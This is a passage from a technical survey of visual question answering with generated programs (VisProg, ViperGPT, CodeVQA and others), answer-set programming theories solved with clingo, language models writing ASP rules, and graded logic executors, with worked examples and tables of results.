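Suppose the question is "What colour is the cup?" and there are two candidate boxes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The VLM gives white 0.55 and blue 0.45 for the first crop, and white 0.05 and blue 0.95 for the second. VisProg would keep only the first box and answer "white". Weighting each crop's answers by the probability of its box and adding them gives white 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35 and blue 0.65, so the answer becomes "blue". This formula assumes that the boxes are alternative guesses about a single cup. If the picture contains two cups of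 different colours, it mixes their colours.

The sum also makes training possible, because a small change in a vision model produces a small change in the final probability. Wan and colleagues trained the vision models inside VisProg using only the final answers as labels. Accuracy on GQA rose from 51.0% to 54.7% with BLIP as the VLM, and from 56.3% to 58.9% with InternVL1.5. These gains come from both the sum and training on tens of thousands of GQA questions, so they don't measure how much early commitment alone had lowered accuracy.

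### The founding results

Both original papers compared their programs with a vision model that received the whole question or phrase. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for the two RefCOCO sets, correct boxes.

| System | Test | With programs | Vision model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | Sample of GQA | 50.5 | 47.8 (ViLT) |
| ViperGPT | GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2) |
| ViperGPT | RefCOCO | 72.0 | 55.0 (GLIP) |
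| ViperGPT | RefCOCO+ | 67.0 | 52.2 (GLIP) |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The vision models are several generations old, and even at the time, systems trained for the tasks scored higher, reaching 72.1% on GQA and 94.0% on RefCOCO. The results attracted attention because the programs outperformed the vision models they called, without any training. Later re-tests of ViperGPT have been less favorable, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured only 36.05% on CLEVR.

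VisProg's score isn't comparable with ViperGPT's. To save money on GPT-3, Gupta and Kembhavi tested at most 20 questions of each of about 100 types, which gives rare types more weight than they have in the full test set. The 50.5% also comes from a vote among five runs, each prompted with different randomly chosen examples. A single run with the best of those prompts scored 48.2%, which is 0.4 points above ViLT, or about eight questions out of 2,000. A single run with 20 hand-picked examples scored 50.0%, but Gupta and Kembhavi had invented four of those examples to cover failures they had seen on other questions. Most of VisProg's advantage over ViLT therefore depended on good examples or on voting.

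The gain on RefCOCO is much larger, and a likely reason is that many of the phrases refer to position. GLIP is good at finding chairs, but finding the "chair at the front" also requires comparing the chairs' distances, which takes one line of Python once MiDaS has estimated the depths. However, ViperGPT's programs can call X-VLM and MiDaS as well as GLIP, so some of the 17 points may come from the extra models.

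Gupta and Kembhavi also examined about 100 runs of each of VisProg's four tasks to find the causes of errors. On GQA, the most common cause was an incorrect program, which affected 16% of the runs. Since about half of all answers were wrong, roughly two thirds of the errors must have had other causes. On NLVR, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two images is true, the main problem was ViLT, and they estimated that a better VLM could raise accuracy by up to 24%. In naming objects, the main problem was the module that gets a list of possible names from GPT-3, and in image editing it was the module that selects a region.

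### Questions about several images

The comparisons in the founding papers leave it unclear how much the program itself contributes. Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation*, object that these comparisons do not separate the benefit of writing programs from the benefits of the language model, the examples in the prompt and the choice of vision models. Their system, CodeVQA, allows a cleaner test of the program's contribution.

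CodeVQA programs are ordinary Python with three visual functions:

- `query` answers a question about one image. It picks out regions that seem relevant to the question, has BLIP write captions for them, and gives the captions to a language model, which produces the answer.
- `get_pos` returns the position of an object.
- `find_matching_image` picks the image from a set that best fits a phrase.

The baseline applies `query` to the original question. It uses the same captions, language model and method of choosing examples as CodeVQA, so any difference comes from the program and the two extra functions. CodeVQA scored 49.0% on GQA, compared with 46.6% for the baseline. On COVR, a set of questions about groups of images, CodeVQA scored 50.7% and the baseline 45.8%. The gap on NLVR was 0.6 points.

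One COVR question asks whether the train next to a platform and the train near the snow have the same colour. CodeVQA's program selects an image for each phrase, gets the colour of the train in each image, and compares the two. The baseline gives the captions of all the images to the language model at once, which may mix them up. On COVR's validation questions, CodeVQA beat the baseline by 0.4 points with three images and by more than six points with four or five.

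The largest gain on GQA, roughly 30%, was on questions about whether something is on the left, right, top or bottom. Captions seldom mention these positions, but the program can find them by comparing two coordinates. However, `get_pos` returns only the point where the image best matches the phrase. If the picture contains two cups, the function itself commits early to one location, and the program can't recover the second cup even with a loop.

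CodeVQA also chooses its examples separately for each question. From a pool of 50 annotated questions, it takes the 12 most similar to the new one (six for sets of images). On 2,000 GQA validation questions, this gave 55.3% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for randomly chosen examples. The baseline improved too, from 49.5% to 52.1%. If a program stops with an error, CodeVQA passes the original question to `query`.

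Subramanian and colleagues examined 100 answers marked wrong on COVR. The vision functions caused far more of the errors than the code that combined them. The researchers blamed irrelevant captions in 31 cases, the step that answers from captions in 25, the choice of image in 12 and the program in 14. In another 14 the answer was arguably right, and in 16 the official answer was wrong or unclear. Some cases had more than one cause.

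Adding a more specialised function didn't reliably help. A detector for counting objects raised accuracy on NLVR by two points but didn't change it on COVR. Some of the new errors came from the programs. For example, one program counted all the boats when the question was how many boats had people in them.

### Writing the program in stages

All the systems described so far write the whole program at once. *Recursive Visual Programming* (Ge, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) lets the language model postpone parts of it. It adds `recursive_query` to the functions ViperGPT's programs can call. When a program calls this function with a smaller question, the language model writes a new program for that question, and the interpreter runs it and returns the result to the calling program. The new program can also call `recursive_query`, down to a depth of ten.

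The outer and inner programs must use the same type for the values they pass to each other. If the outer program needs true or false but the inner one returns the word "no", `if answer:` treats it as a yes, because Python counts any non-empty text as true. Ge and colleagues therefore include the type in the question, as in "Return a bool, is there a black cat in the picture?" When GPT-3.5 wrote the code, this instruction reduced the share of wrong return types from 56% to zero.

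Accuracy on GQA rose to 45.62%, from 44.63% for ViperGPT re-run with the same language model. The gain was larger for complicated questions. It was between seven and eight points for questions with one or two relations between objects, compared with 1.2 points for questions with none.

Only 309 of the 12,578 questions in GQA's test-dev set led to recursive programs. On these, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.2%, or 44 more correct answers. The overall gain of 0.99 points corresponds to about 125 questions. If both figures come from the same runs, most of the improvement was on questions where the program never called the new function. That part of the improvement may have come from the different examples in the prompt, or from chance.

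Splitting the question doesn't improve the vision models. Ge and colleagues checked 50 recursive programs that gave wrong answers and attributed 52% of the errors to the vision models and 40% to the logic within or between the pieces. The programs can also still commit too early to one detected object. In one example, the smaller question asks for the tennis racket to the right of the athlete, and its program begins with `find("athlete")[0]`, which selects the first athlete in the list of detections. For questions that need recursion, the method takes about twice as long as ViperGPT and costs about three times as much.

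### Writing several programs and choosing one

Another approach is to write many complete programs for the same question. *Pyramid Coder* (Shen, Inoue and Shinoda, 2024) builds on CodeVQA and works in three stages. The language model first rephrases the question in several ways. It then writes several programs for each version, and the interpreter runs them all on the image. Finally, the language model chooses one of the resulting answers, along with the clearest program that produced it.

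With the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama, this raised accuracy on 2,000 GQA validation questions from 48.0% to 51.3%. The gain on the test-dev set was smaller, from 42.8% to 43.4%. Rephrasing was the essential stage. Without it, accuracy on the validation questions was 47.8%, no better than CodeVQA's single program. Leaving out the language model's final choice lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

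Generating many programs helps when some of them are based on a misreading of the question, but much less when the detector is wrong, because they all call the same detector and can return the same wrong answer. The language model that picks the answer has no access to the image, so it can reject "yes" as a reply to "What colour is the bowl?" but can't determine whether "black" or "white" is correct. The programs that Shen and colleagues show also take the first bowl, the first man and the first blond woman from their lists, and generating more programs makes no difference if every candidate does this.

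### Small generators trained on templates

Many questions need the same program with different words in it. "Are the cat and the T-shirt the same colour?" and "Is the vase the same shape as the table?" both require finding two objects, classifying each by some property and comparing the results. Shlapentokh-Rothman, Wang and Hoiem (2024), in *Can We Generate Visual Programs Without Prompting LLMs?*, use this similarity to replace the large language model with two models of fewer than a billion parameters each. The first picks a template, which is a program with gaps, and the second fills the gaps with words such as "vase" and "shape".

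The training data began with only 50 annotated programs. More were made by swapping words in the question and the program together, so that a dog and a sofa became a bear and a desk. Programs were then generated for 500 questions with known answers, and those that gave the right answer were added to the training data. A faulty program can still give the right answer, particularly to a yes-or-no question, so the added programs probably include some faulty ones.

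The small models scored 42.0% on GQA, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o-mini with a long prompt. They generated 71 programs a second, compared with 1.3 for GPT-4o-mini, and cost $0.19 to train and run, compared with $6.94. But executing each program took 3.4 seconds on average, so the total time per question fell only from about 4.1 seconds to 3.4.

The two methods were either both right or both wrong on 91% of a sample of 200 questions. Most of the errors came from the vision models and from ambiguous questions, which suggests that a better program generator would help little on GQA. But the small models fell further behind on long programs, and they can only choose whole templates.

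Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues also changed ViperGPT's functions so that the detector always returns an object. A program can then no longer fail because of an empty list, but if the object isn't there, the program continues with whatever the detector returned. They also removed the lines that pass a question to the VLM when something goes wrong. ViperGPT had relied heavily on those lines. Without them, its accuracy on GQA fell from 47.3% to 26.0%.

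All of these systems use a fixed list of vision functions. *PyVision* (2025) argues that such a list restricts the tasks a system can handle and makes its accuracy depend on outside models. It gives a multimodal model only Python and lets the model write its own image-processing tools over several turns. Because this model takes images as input, it can look at the picture before choosing the next step, which the code generators in VisProg and ViperGPT could not do.

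## Logic programs solved over a list of facts about the image

In a logic program, the programmer writes conditions, and a solver looks for a set of facts that meets all of them at once. By contrast, a Python program that begins with `find("cup")[0]` selects one cup before it checks anything about the laptop. Answer-set programming (ASP) is a language for writing logic programs. A group at the Vienna University of Technology has used it to build systems for CLEVR, GQA and CLEGR-V, which is a set of questions about drawn transit maps.

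### How answer-set programming works

An ASP program consists of facts and rules. A fact holds unconditionally. Suppose a picture contains two red spheres, `s1` and `s2`, and a brown cube `b` behind `s1`:

```
red(s1).   sphere(s1).
red(s2).   sphere(s2).
brown(b).  behind(b,s1).
```

Four rules are enough to ask whether there is a brown object behind every red sphere:

```
backed(X) :- red(X), sphere(X), brown(Y), behind(Y,X).
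gap       :- red(X), sphere(X), not backed(X).
ans(no)   :- gap.
ans(yes)  :- not gap.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. Capital letters are variables, which the solver replaces with the objects in the facts.

The solver derives `backed(s1)` from the cube. No rule yields `backed(s2)`, so `not backed(s2)` holds, and the solver then derives `gap` and `ans(no)`. Under this reading of "not", called negation as failure, `not p` holds when the program gives no way to derive `p`. Negation as failure treats the list of facts as complete. If the detector misses a brown object behind `s2`, the program still answers "no", as it would if nothing were there.

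An answer set is a set of statements that the rules support and that includes everything the rules require. Eiter and colleagues define it by taking a candidate set and keeping only the rules whose bodies are true in that set. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies all the kept rules and no smaller subset of it does. The second condition excludes unsupported statements, such as a claim that `s1` is brown.

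A program can have several answer sets:

```
cube     :- not cylinder.
cylinder :- not cube.
```

One answer set contains only `cube` and the other only `cylinder`. A set with both fails the test because it makes both rule bodies false. This leaves no rules, so the smallest model is the empty set. Some other programs have no answer set.

Three further constructs control which answer sets exist and which one the solver prefers:

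- A choice rule offers alternatives. `{ shape(7,cube) ; shape(7,cylinder) } = 1.` makes object 7 either a cube or a cylinder.
- A constraint is a rule without a head. `:- shape(7,cube), shape(8,cube).` rules out every answer set in which objects 7 and 8 are both cubes.
- A weak constraint attaches a cost. `:~ shape(7,cylinder). [3]` adds 3 to the cost of any answer set in which object 7 is a cylinder, and the solver looks for the lowest total.

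### Scene, question and theory

The Vienna systems give a solver called clingo three inputs. The scene facts come from the vision models, with one `obj(...)` fact for each object. A snippet for CLEVR describes three objects:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | small | green | rubber | cube |
| 1 | small | blue | metal | cylinder |
| 2 | small | green | rubber | cube |

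The question facts list the operations that lead to the answer, each with a step number. For "Is there a small green cube in the scene?", Eiter and colleagues begin with `scene(0)`, which makes every object a candidate. The filters `filter_small(1)`, `filter_green(2)` and `filter_cube(3)` follow. The last three facts are `unique(4)`, `exists(5)` and `end(6)`.

The third input is the theory, a fixed set of rules that gives each operation its meaning. With the names changed for readability, some of the CLEVR rules are:

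```
candidate(T+1,X) :- scene(T), object(X).
candidate(T+1,X) :- filter_small(T), candidate(T,X), has_size(X,small).
candidate(T+1,X) :- unique(T), candidate(T,X).
:- unique(T), candidate(T,X), candidate(T,Y), X != Y.
```

Here `candidate(T,X)` means that object X is still under consideration when step T begins. The theory has 72 rules for CLEVR, 60 for GQA and 56 for CLEGR-V. It stays the same for every question, so a program generator has to write only a handful of facts for each new one. *Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate GQA questions into these facts. However, a question can use only the operations the theory defines, much as NS-VQA is limited to a fixed list of functions.

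The order of the question facts doesn't affect the result, even though they describe a sequence of steps like an imperative program, because the numbers in them link each step to its input. In GQA the links are explicit. The fact `and(11,4,10)` makes step 11 combine the results of steps 4 and 10, so the steps of a question can form a tree.

### Two green cubes and no answer

Eiter and colleagues illustrate the scene, the question and the rules separately and do not run them together. Running them together by hand shows how strict a constraint is.

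| Question fact | Objects that remain afterwards |
|---|---|
| `scene(0)` | 0, 1, 2 |
| `filter_small(1)` | 0, 1, 2 |
| `filter_green(2)` | 0, 2 |
| `filter_cube(3)` | 0, 2 |
| `unique(4)` | none permitted: two objects violate the constraint |

Objects 0 and 2 are both small green cubes, and the constraint forbids two different objects at a `unique` step. It removes the only possible answer set, so the solver returns nothing. Without the `unique` step, and with the later steps renumbered, either cube satisfies the test for existence and the answer is "yes". (The snippet also spells the operation `exists`, while the full theory defines `exist`. The mismatch alone would leave the question unanswered.)

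The English question doesn't assume that there is only one small green cube, so its translation shouldn't include `unique`. `unique` is for questions that presuppose exactly one, such as those about "the" cube. If that presupposition fails at any step, the whole question goes unanswered, even if the other steps are correct. A Python program with `[0]` would have taken the first of the cubes and continued.

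The full CLEVR example from Eiter and colleagues has ten objects and four `unique` steps. In English, the question is roughly whether the small rubber cube behind the large green metal object has the same colour as the large rubber cube to the left of the large green metal sphere. Each description fits one object in the scene. The two cubes are green and grey, so the answer is "no".

Suppose the detector reports the large red metal sphere in that scene as green. Two objects then match "large green metal sphere", and the question has no answer, so the failure is visible. If the detector instead misses one of the cubes, the constraint is still satisfied. The program finds no pair of equal colours, and negation as failure turns that into "no", even if the cubes really have the same colour. A missing object can therefore produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

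The GQA theory treats `unique` more leniently:

```
{ candidate(Out,X) : candidate(In,X) } = 1 :- unique(Out,In).
:~ unique(Out,In), candidate(Out,X), weight(X,W). [W,Out,X]
```

The choice rule keeps exactly one of the candidates from the input step `In`. The weak constraint penalizes each choice by the object's weight, so the solver prefers the candidate with the lowest weight. Unlike `[0]`, this choice isn't final, because the theory also contains the constraint `:- not ans(_).`, which rejects any set without an answer. If the preferred object leaves a later step with no answer, the solver takes another one. But if there are no candidates, the question again has no answer set.

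### Describing a route without a search procedure

Transit maps show what this style makes easy. One question in CLEGR-V asks how many stations lie between two others on the shortest route. Reduced to one pair of stations and one kind of track, the theory's rules for this are:

```
{ selected(X,Y) ; selected(Y,X) } 1 :- edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- selected(X,Y).
path(X,Z) :- path(X,Y), path(Y,Z).
:- not path(schwairs,pfoiark).
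#minimize { 1,X,Y : selected(X,Y) }.
```

The choice rule lets the solver select each piece of track in one direction or leave it out. The next two rules define a path as any chain of selected pieces. The constraint discards selections that do not connect the two stations, and the last line minimizes the number of pieces. On Eiter and colleagues' map, Schwairs and Pfoiark are both neighbours of a station called Mcciourly, so two pieces of track are enough and the answer is one station.

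These lines don't specify where the search starts or which station to visit next. A Python programmer would have to write that procedure or call a library that contains it. To avoid a closed station, a logic programmer adds one constraint and changes nothing else.

The solver still has to do the search. The printed map has 22 pieces of track with three options each, or about 31 billion combinations. The solver rules out most of them in large groups without listing them.

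Reading the map is another source of error. *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Graph Question Answering with LLMs for Language Parsing* (Bauer, Eiter and colleagues, 2023) combined a tool that recognises graphs in pictures, a text-recognition network and an ASP theory. The system answered 73% of questions correctly from the images.

### Keeping several labels for one object

A choice rule can also keep the vision model's uncertainty in the program. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to encode a CLEVR scene. The deterministic encoding gives each object one label. The non-deterministic encoding gives the solver several possible labels for an object, and the rest of the program determines which one is selected.

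A threshold determines which predictions the solver can use. It depends on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the network's confidence scores:

threshold = μ − α·σ

For instance, with a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.15 and α = 3, predictions above 0.35 pass. With a larger α, more alternatives pass.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the cylinder?" and the only red object scores 0.55 as a cube and 0.40 as a cylinder. No other object could be a cylinder. With one label per object, the scene contains no cylinder and the question has no answer. With both labels, the program can contain:

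```
{ shape(7,cube) ; shape(7,cylinder) } = 1.
:~ shape(7,cube).     [598]
:~ shape(7,cylinder). [916]
```

Each penalty here is −1000·ln(p), rounded, where p is the confidence score. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the combination of labels with the lowest total penalty is the most probable one, provided that the errors are independent. "Cube" has a lower penalty than "cylinder", but it leaves the question unanswered, so `:- not ans(_).` rejects it. The solver therefore chooses "cylinder", with a penalty of 916, and answers "red".

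In the 2022 experiments, the non-deterministic encoding gave good results even with poorly trained networks, while the deterministic encoding did worse. The threshold also affects speed by limiting how many labels are considered for each object. Ten objects with two possible labels each have 1,024 combinations, but with CLEVR's full 96 labels each they would have more than 10¹⁹. The 2022 pipeline ran more efficiently than related systems that consider a wider range of labels, and lost little accuracy.

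Because the question influences the labels, a mistaken question can cause a labeling error. If someone asks about a red cylinder but the red object is a cube, the solver relabels the cube as a cylinder to make the question answerable. Only the threshold can prevent this, by removing "cylinder" from the object's possible labels.

The answer set with the most probable combination of labels doesn't always contain the most probable answer. If one combination has probability 0.4 and gives "red", while two others have 0.3 each and give "blue", the solver returns "red", even though "blue" has a total probability of 0.6. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, computes such totals but needs more computation.

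### Tracing an answer back to the facts

Every statement in an answer set follows from particular rules and facts, so a program can list the reasons for an answer. For the question "Is the frisbee yellow?" about a photograph with a yellow frisbee, the GQA theory derives `ans(yes)` because the final step holds "yes". That step holds "yes" because object 2718 reached it and is yellow, and the object reached it because its class is frisbee. If the answer is wrong, a person can trace these reasons back to the false fact.

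Eiter, Hadl and their colleagues applied an existing explanation tool to their GQA system. They also had the system explain answers from more opaque models. Such an explanation can show which facts in the picture would support an answer, but not that the opaque model used those facts, because the system's rules played no part in producing its answer.

### Restoring deleted rules with a language model

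A fixed theory needs new rules whenever questions require a new operation, and few people write ASP fluently. In their 2026 study of rule distillation, Eiter and colleagues tested whether language models could write the rules. They took a complete theory, deleted every rule that mentions one operation, and had a language model write the missing rules. Deleting `select`, which nearly every GQA question uses, reduced accuracy to 9.60%.

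The prompt includes a short introduction to ASP, the remaining theory, and a description of how the scene and question facts work. The procedure then goes through up to ten randomly sampled examples that use the deleted operation. For each one it takes these steps:

1. Clingo tries to answer the question with the current theory. If the answer is right, the procedure moves on to the next example.
2. The language model proposes rules in response to three prompts. One asks for five alternative solutions, and the other two ask for step-by-step reasoning in a short or a detailed form.
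3. If clingo reports a syntax error in a proposal, the model receives the error message and corrects the rule.
4. If the rule runs but gives the wrong answer, the model receives both the wrong answer and the right one, and rewrites the rule.
5. A regression test checks that the rule still gives correct answers on the examples that led to earlier additions. A rule that passes joins the theory.

The printed pseudocode does not retest the current example after step 4. Unless the actual code does, an unsuccessful repair can enter the theory, especially at the start, when there are no earlier examples to check it against.

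Eiter and colleagues illustrate three kinds of error with `verify_attr`, the operation that checks whether an object has a certain property:

- In a syntactic error, the model puts the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") into a rule, although ASP has no such symbol.
- In a semantic error, the rule runs but demands too much. One rule confirms a property only if the object is also burnt.
- In a regressive error, the rule solves the current example and spoils an earlier one. One such rule makes the program derive both "yes" and "no" for an uncooked red lobster.

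The table shows the average accuracy in percent after restoration, taken over all the operations tested and five runs of each.

| Model | GQA | CLEVR | CLEGR-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.89 | 100.00 | 98.45 |
| GPT-4o | 99.18 | 99.38 | 97.28 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 99.54 | 97.96 | 88.54 |
| Mistral Large | 99.00 | 98.74 | 87.17 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 88.45 | 94.07 | 86.76 |

These averages overstate how well the weaker models did. When a model produced no usable rules for an operation, Eiter and colleagues recorded the accuracy of the incomplete theory, which still answers every question that doesn't need the missing operation. LLaMA 3 produced no usable rules for four of the nine CLEVR operations and nine of the eleven CLEGR-V operations, yet its averages are 94% and 87%.

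The differences are clearer in individual operations. On `select`, LLaMA 3 averaged 32.2%, while the other four models each averaged at least 99.5%. LLaMA's standard deviation was 39 points, so it probably succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Even Gemini 3 Pro's scores varied on transit maps. It scored 100% on shortest paths, 95.6% on another path operation, and 86.1% on whether two stations are adjacent, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Several transit operations need recursive rules like the one for `path`, but no GQA or CLEVR operation does.

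The repair steps and extra prompts helped some models and hurt others. Without either kind of repair, GPT-4o's average on CLEGR-V fell from 97.3% to 86.9%. LLaMA 3's average on CLEVR rose from 94.1% to 98.9%. Eiter and colleagues suspect that long prompts overburden the smaller models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on CLEVR with or without each technique.

In this study, the language model writes general rules that apply to every question using the operation, whereas a ViperGPT program answers only the question it was written for. The restored theories answered test sets of about 10,000 questions for GQA and 15,000 for CLEVR without another call to the language model. The models typically produced no new rules after one to four of the ten examples.

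The experiment used correct parses of all the scenes and questions, and the theories were correct before the deletions. The percentages therefore measure how well a model can write rules. They don't indicate how often a complete system would answer correctly from an image.

Restoring a deleted rule might also be easier than inventing one, because the model can imitate similar rules that remain in the theory. Eiter and colleagues therefore defined four operations that GQA lacks and created 500 test examples for each. GPT-4o scored 100% on counting the objects of a class, finding isolated objects, and deciding whether a chain of relations connects two objects. It scored about 97% on deciding whether one object is between two others. LLaMA 3 produced no rules for counting.

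Some models wrote more rules than necessary. For `unique` in CLEVR, GPT-4o's output contained an average of 8.8 rules that a pruning procedure could remove, while Gemini 3 Pro's contained none. The procedure leaves out one rule at a time, checks whether the answers on a sample stay the same, and finally deletes every rule whose omission didn't change them. As printed, the procedure can delete too many rules. If two rules do the same job, leaving out either one doesn't change the answers, so the procedure deletes both.

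### Writing a whole theory from an empty file

*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) removes the initial theory. A language model agent starts from an empty file and works for up to an hour. It can read 100 training examples, edit the theory and run clingo on any example to compare the result with the correct answer. The final theory is then tested on 200 new questions. The scenes and questions again come from the datasets' annotations.

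The experiments used CLEVR, GQA and CLEVRER. CLEVRER is a set of questions about short videos of colliding objects, and some of them ask what would have happened if one object had been absent. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Author of the theory | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 77.5 | none available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
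| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 |

The Claude models did much better with access to the solver. When Sonnet wrote the GQA theory in one attempt, with ten examples in the prompt and no tools, none of its three theories ran. Opus scored 46.7% under the same conditions. GPT-5's single attempts, by contrast, averaged 50.2% on GQA, more than it scored as an agent.

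Higuera Ruiz and colleagues distinguish four ways a theory can fail on a question: the solver cannot read the theory, cannot replace its variables with objects, derives no answer, or derives a wrong one. GPT-5's failures on GQA were mostly missing answers. Its GQA theories averaged 65 rules, against 343 for Opus, and left many kinds of question uncovered. Length alone doesn't explain the scores, though, because Sonnet did slightly better than Opus with 175 rules.

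Smaller models often failed to write a valid program. All 24 sessions with gpt-oss-120b ended after one or two tool calls, with the file still empty. Of the 19 theories Qwen3.5-9B completed, 12 had syntax errors that prevented clingo from reading them.

The 77.5% result for the handwritten GQA theory is surprising, because Eiter and colleagues describe theirs as always correct on perfect input. The two studies count 57 and 60 rules and may encode the scenes differently. But if the theory in GS-VQA has similar gaps, its vision models cause less of its shortfall on GQA than that description implies.

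A theory by Sonnet that answered all 200 questions has rules that a handwritten theory might lack. They count a laptop as a device and a teddy bear as a toy, match "he" with men and boys, and link "horse" with "horses". Many of these rules compensate for inconsistent labels in GQA. They raise the score on that dataset, but photographs with different labels would need different rules.

A theory can also get a perfect score without fully defining every operation. In one of Opus's CLEVR theories, `unique` passes on whatever it receives, with no constraint against two objects. The theory still answered all 200 questions correctly, presumably because a description such as "the large sphere" fits exactly one object when the scene facts are correct. If a real detector reported the same sphere twice, once as red and once as brown, the handwritten theory would give no answer to a question about its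 colour. Opus's theory would give both colours, and the scoring rule for open-ended questions would count that as correct if either was right.

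## Logic programs that compute with degrees of truth

A solver such as clingo can weigh uncertain labels against each other, but in each answer set object 7 is still either a cube or a cylinder. A graded executor instead combines graded scores with arithmetic and decides only when it has to output an answer. The scores can come from a VLM's logits for "Yes" and "No", as described earlier, or from small networks trained to produce them.

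### Arithmetic for "and", "every" and "the"

Each logical word becomes a formula. The table gives a common set, close to the one that Kamali and Kordjamshidi use.

| In the program | What the executor computes |
|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b), or the product a × b |
| a or b | max(a, b) |
| not a | 1 − a |
| if a then b | max(1 − a, b) |
| some object is a | the largest score for a among the objects |
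| every object is a | the smallest score for a among the objects |
| the object that is a | a softmax, which gives each object a weight |
| how many objects are a | the sum of the scores for a |

When every score is 0 or 1, all of these formulas except the softmax give the same results as ordinary logic and counting. The softmax, which a VLM uses to turn logits into token probabilities, is applied here to objects instead of tokens. It gives object i the weight exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). The weights add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities that "the sphere" refers to each object.

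For a relation such as "behind", taking the largest score over y ("some y") leaves a single score for each x.

### The red spheres, with three objects

Take the question "Is there a brown object behind every red sphere?" and a picture with three objects. The scores are invented.

| Object | Red | Sphere | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a ball at the front | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2, an orange-looking ball at the back | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
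| 3, a brown cube between them | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The cube scores 0.80 for being behind ball 1 and 0.30 for being behind ball 2. Ball 2 scores 0.90 for being behind ball 1 and 0.70 for being behind the cube. Ball 1 scores 0.10 for being behind ball 2 and 0.20 for being behind the cube. No object is behind itself.

For ball 1, the executor looks for the best candidate to be the brown object. The cube gets min(0.90, 0.80) = 0.80 and ball 2 gets min(0.20, 0.90) = 0.20, so "something brown is behind it" scores 0.80. The same calculation for the other objects gives:

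| x | x is a red sphere | Something brown is behind x | If the first, then the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(0.90, 0.95) = 0.90 | 0.80 | max(0.10, 0.80) = 0.80 |
| 2 | min(0.55, 0.90) = 0.55 | 0.30 | max(0.45, 0.30) = 0.45 |
| 3 | min(0.10, 0.05) = 0.05 | 0.20 | max(0.95, 0.20) = 0.95 |

"Every" takes the smallest number in the last column, 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.5, the answer is "no", but only narrowly. The 0.45 is 1 − 0.55, so the answer depends on whether ball 2 is red.

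### When grading can change the answer

A crisp program that thresholds every score at 0.5 before it starts would also answer "no". More generally, if a formula contains only min, max and 1 − a, and no input is exactly 0.5, thresholding its final score at 0.5 gives the same answer as thresholding every input at 0.5 and then applying ordinary logic.

The proof is by induction on the size of the formula. If the formula is a single predicate, both methods cut the same number at the same place. For a larger formula, assume that the claim already holds for its parts a and b. Then:

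- min(a, b) is above 0.5 exactly when both a and b are, which is how "and" works in ordinary logic.
- max(a, b) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is, which is how "or" works.
- 1 − a is above 0.5 exactly when a is below 0.5, which is how "not" works.

The same steps apply to "every" and "some", which repeat min and max over a finite list of objects, and to "if", which is max(1 − a, b). No tie can arise at an intermediate step, because each result is one of the input scores or 1 minus one of them.

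So keeping the 0.55 for "red" until the end can't change a yes-or-no answer by itself. Using degrees of truth changes answers only if the program uses products, sums, a softmax or a choice of the best match, or if training has changed the scores. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) note in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* that their graded executor can switch to crisp operations after training.

Multiplying degrees of truth can change the answer about the red spheres. Ball 2 is now a red sphere to degree 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495, and something brown is behind it to degree 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The "if" formula gives max(0.505, 0.27) = 0.505, which is still the smallest of the three results, so the answer becomes "yes". If the scores are reliable probabilities and the judgements of colour and shape are independent, ball 2 is slightly more likely not to be a red sphere, and the product is the better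 rule. But products shrink as descriptions get longer, so an object that scores 0.85 on each of five predicates gets only 0.44 for all five.

Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, apply the rules for independent probabilities to "every" and "some" as well:

every: a(1) × a(2) × … × a(N)

some: 1 − (1 − a(1)) × (1 − a(2)) × … × (1 − a(N))

With this version of "some", weak evidence accumulates. If each of ten objects scores 0.1 for "purple", the score for "there is a purple object" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and the answer is "yes" although no object looks purple. Using the largest single score instead would give 0.1 and the answer "no".

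### Best matches and counts

When two objects fit "the cube", a softmax gives every object a weight rather than leaving the question unanswered or taking the first match. Mao and colleagues first convert the scores to logits, so an object with score a gets a weight proportional to its odds, a/(1 − a). For three objects that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 for "cube", the odds are 19, 9 and 0.11, and the weights are 0.68, 0.32 and 0.004. If the program then looks up the colour of "the cube", the colours of the first two objects both contribute to the answer.

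Choosing the best match can also find an object that a cutoff would reject. If someone asks for the small cylinder and the best candidate scores 0.45, a crisp filter with a higher cutoff returns an empty list, while the graded program still ranks that candidate first. This suits referring expression grounding, where the phrase is supposed to have a target, but is less suitable when the object may not exist.

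Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *NeSyCoCo*, object that the softmax distorts scores. In the example, it turned a gap of 0.05 between the first two objects into a gap of 0.36. If two objects both score 0.95, each gets a weight just below 0.5. Their replacement subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range:

(a − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

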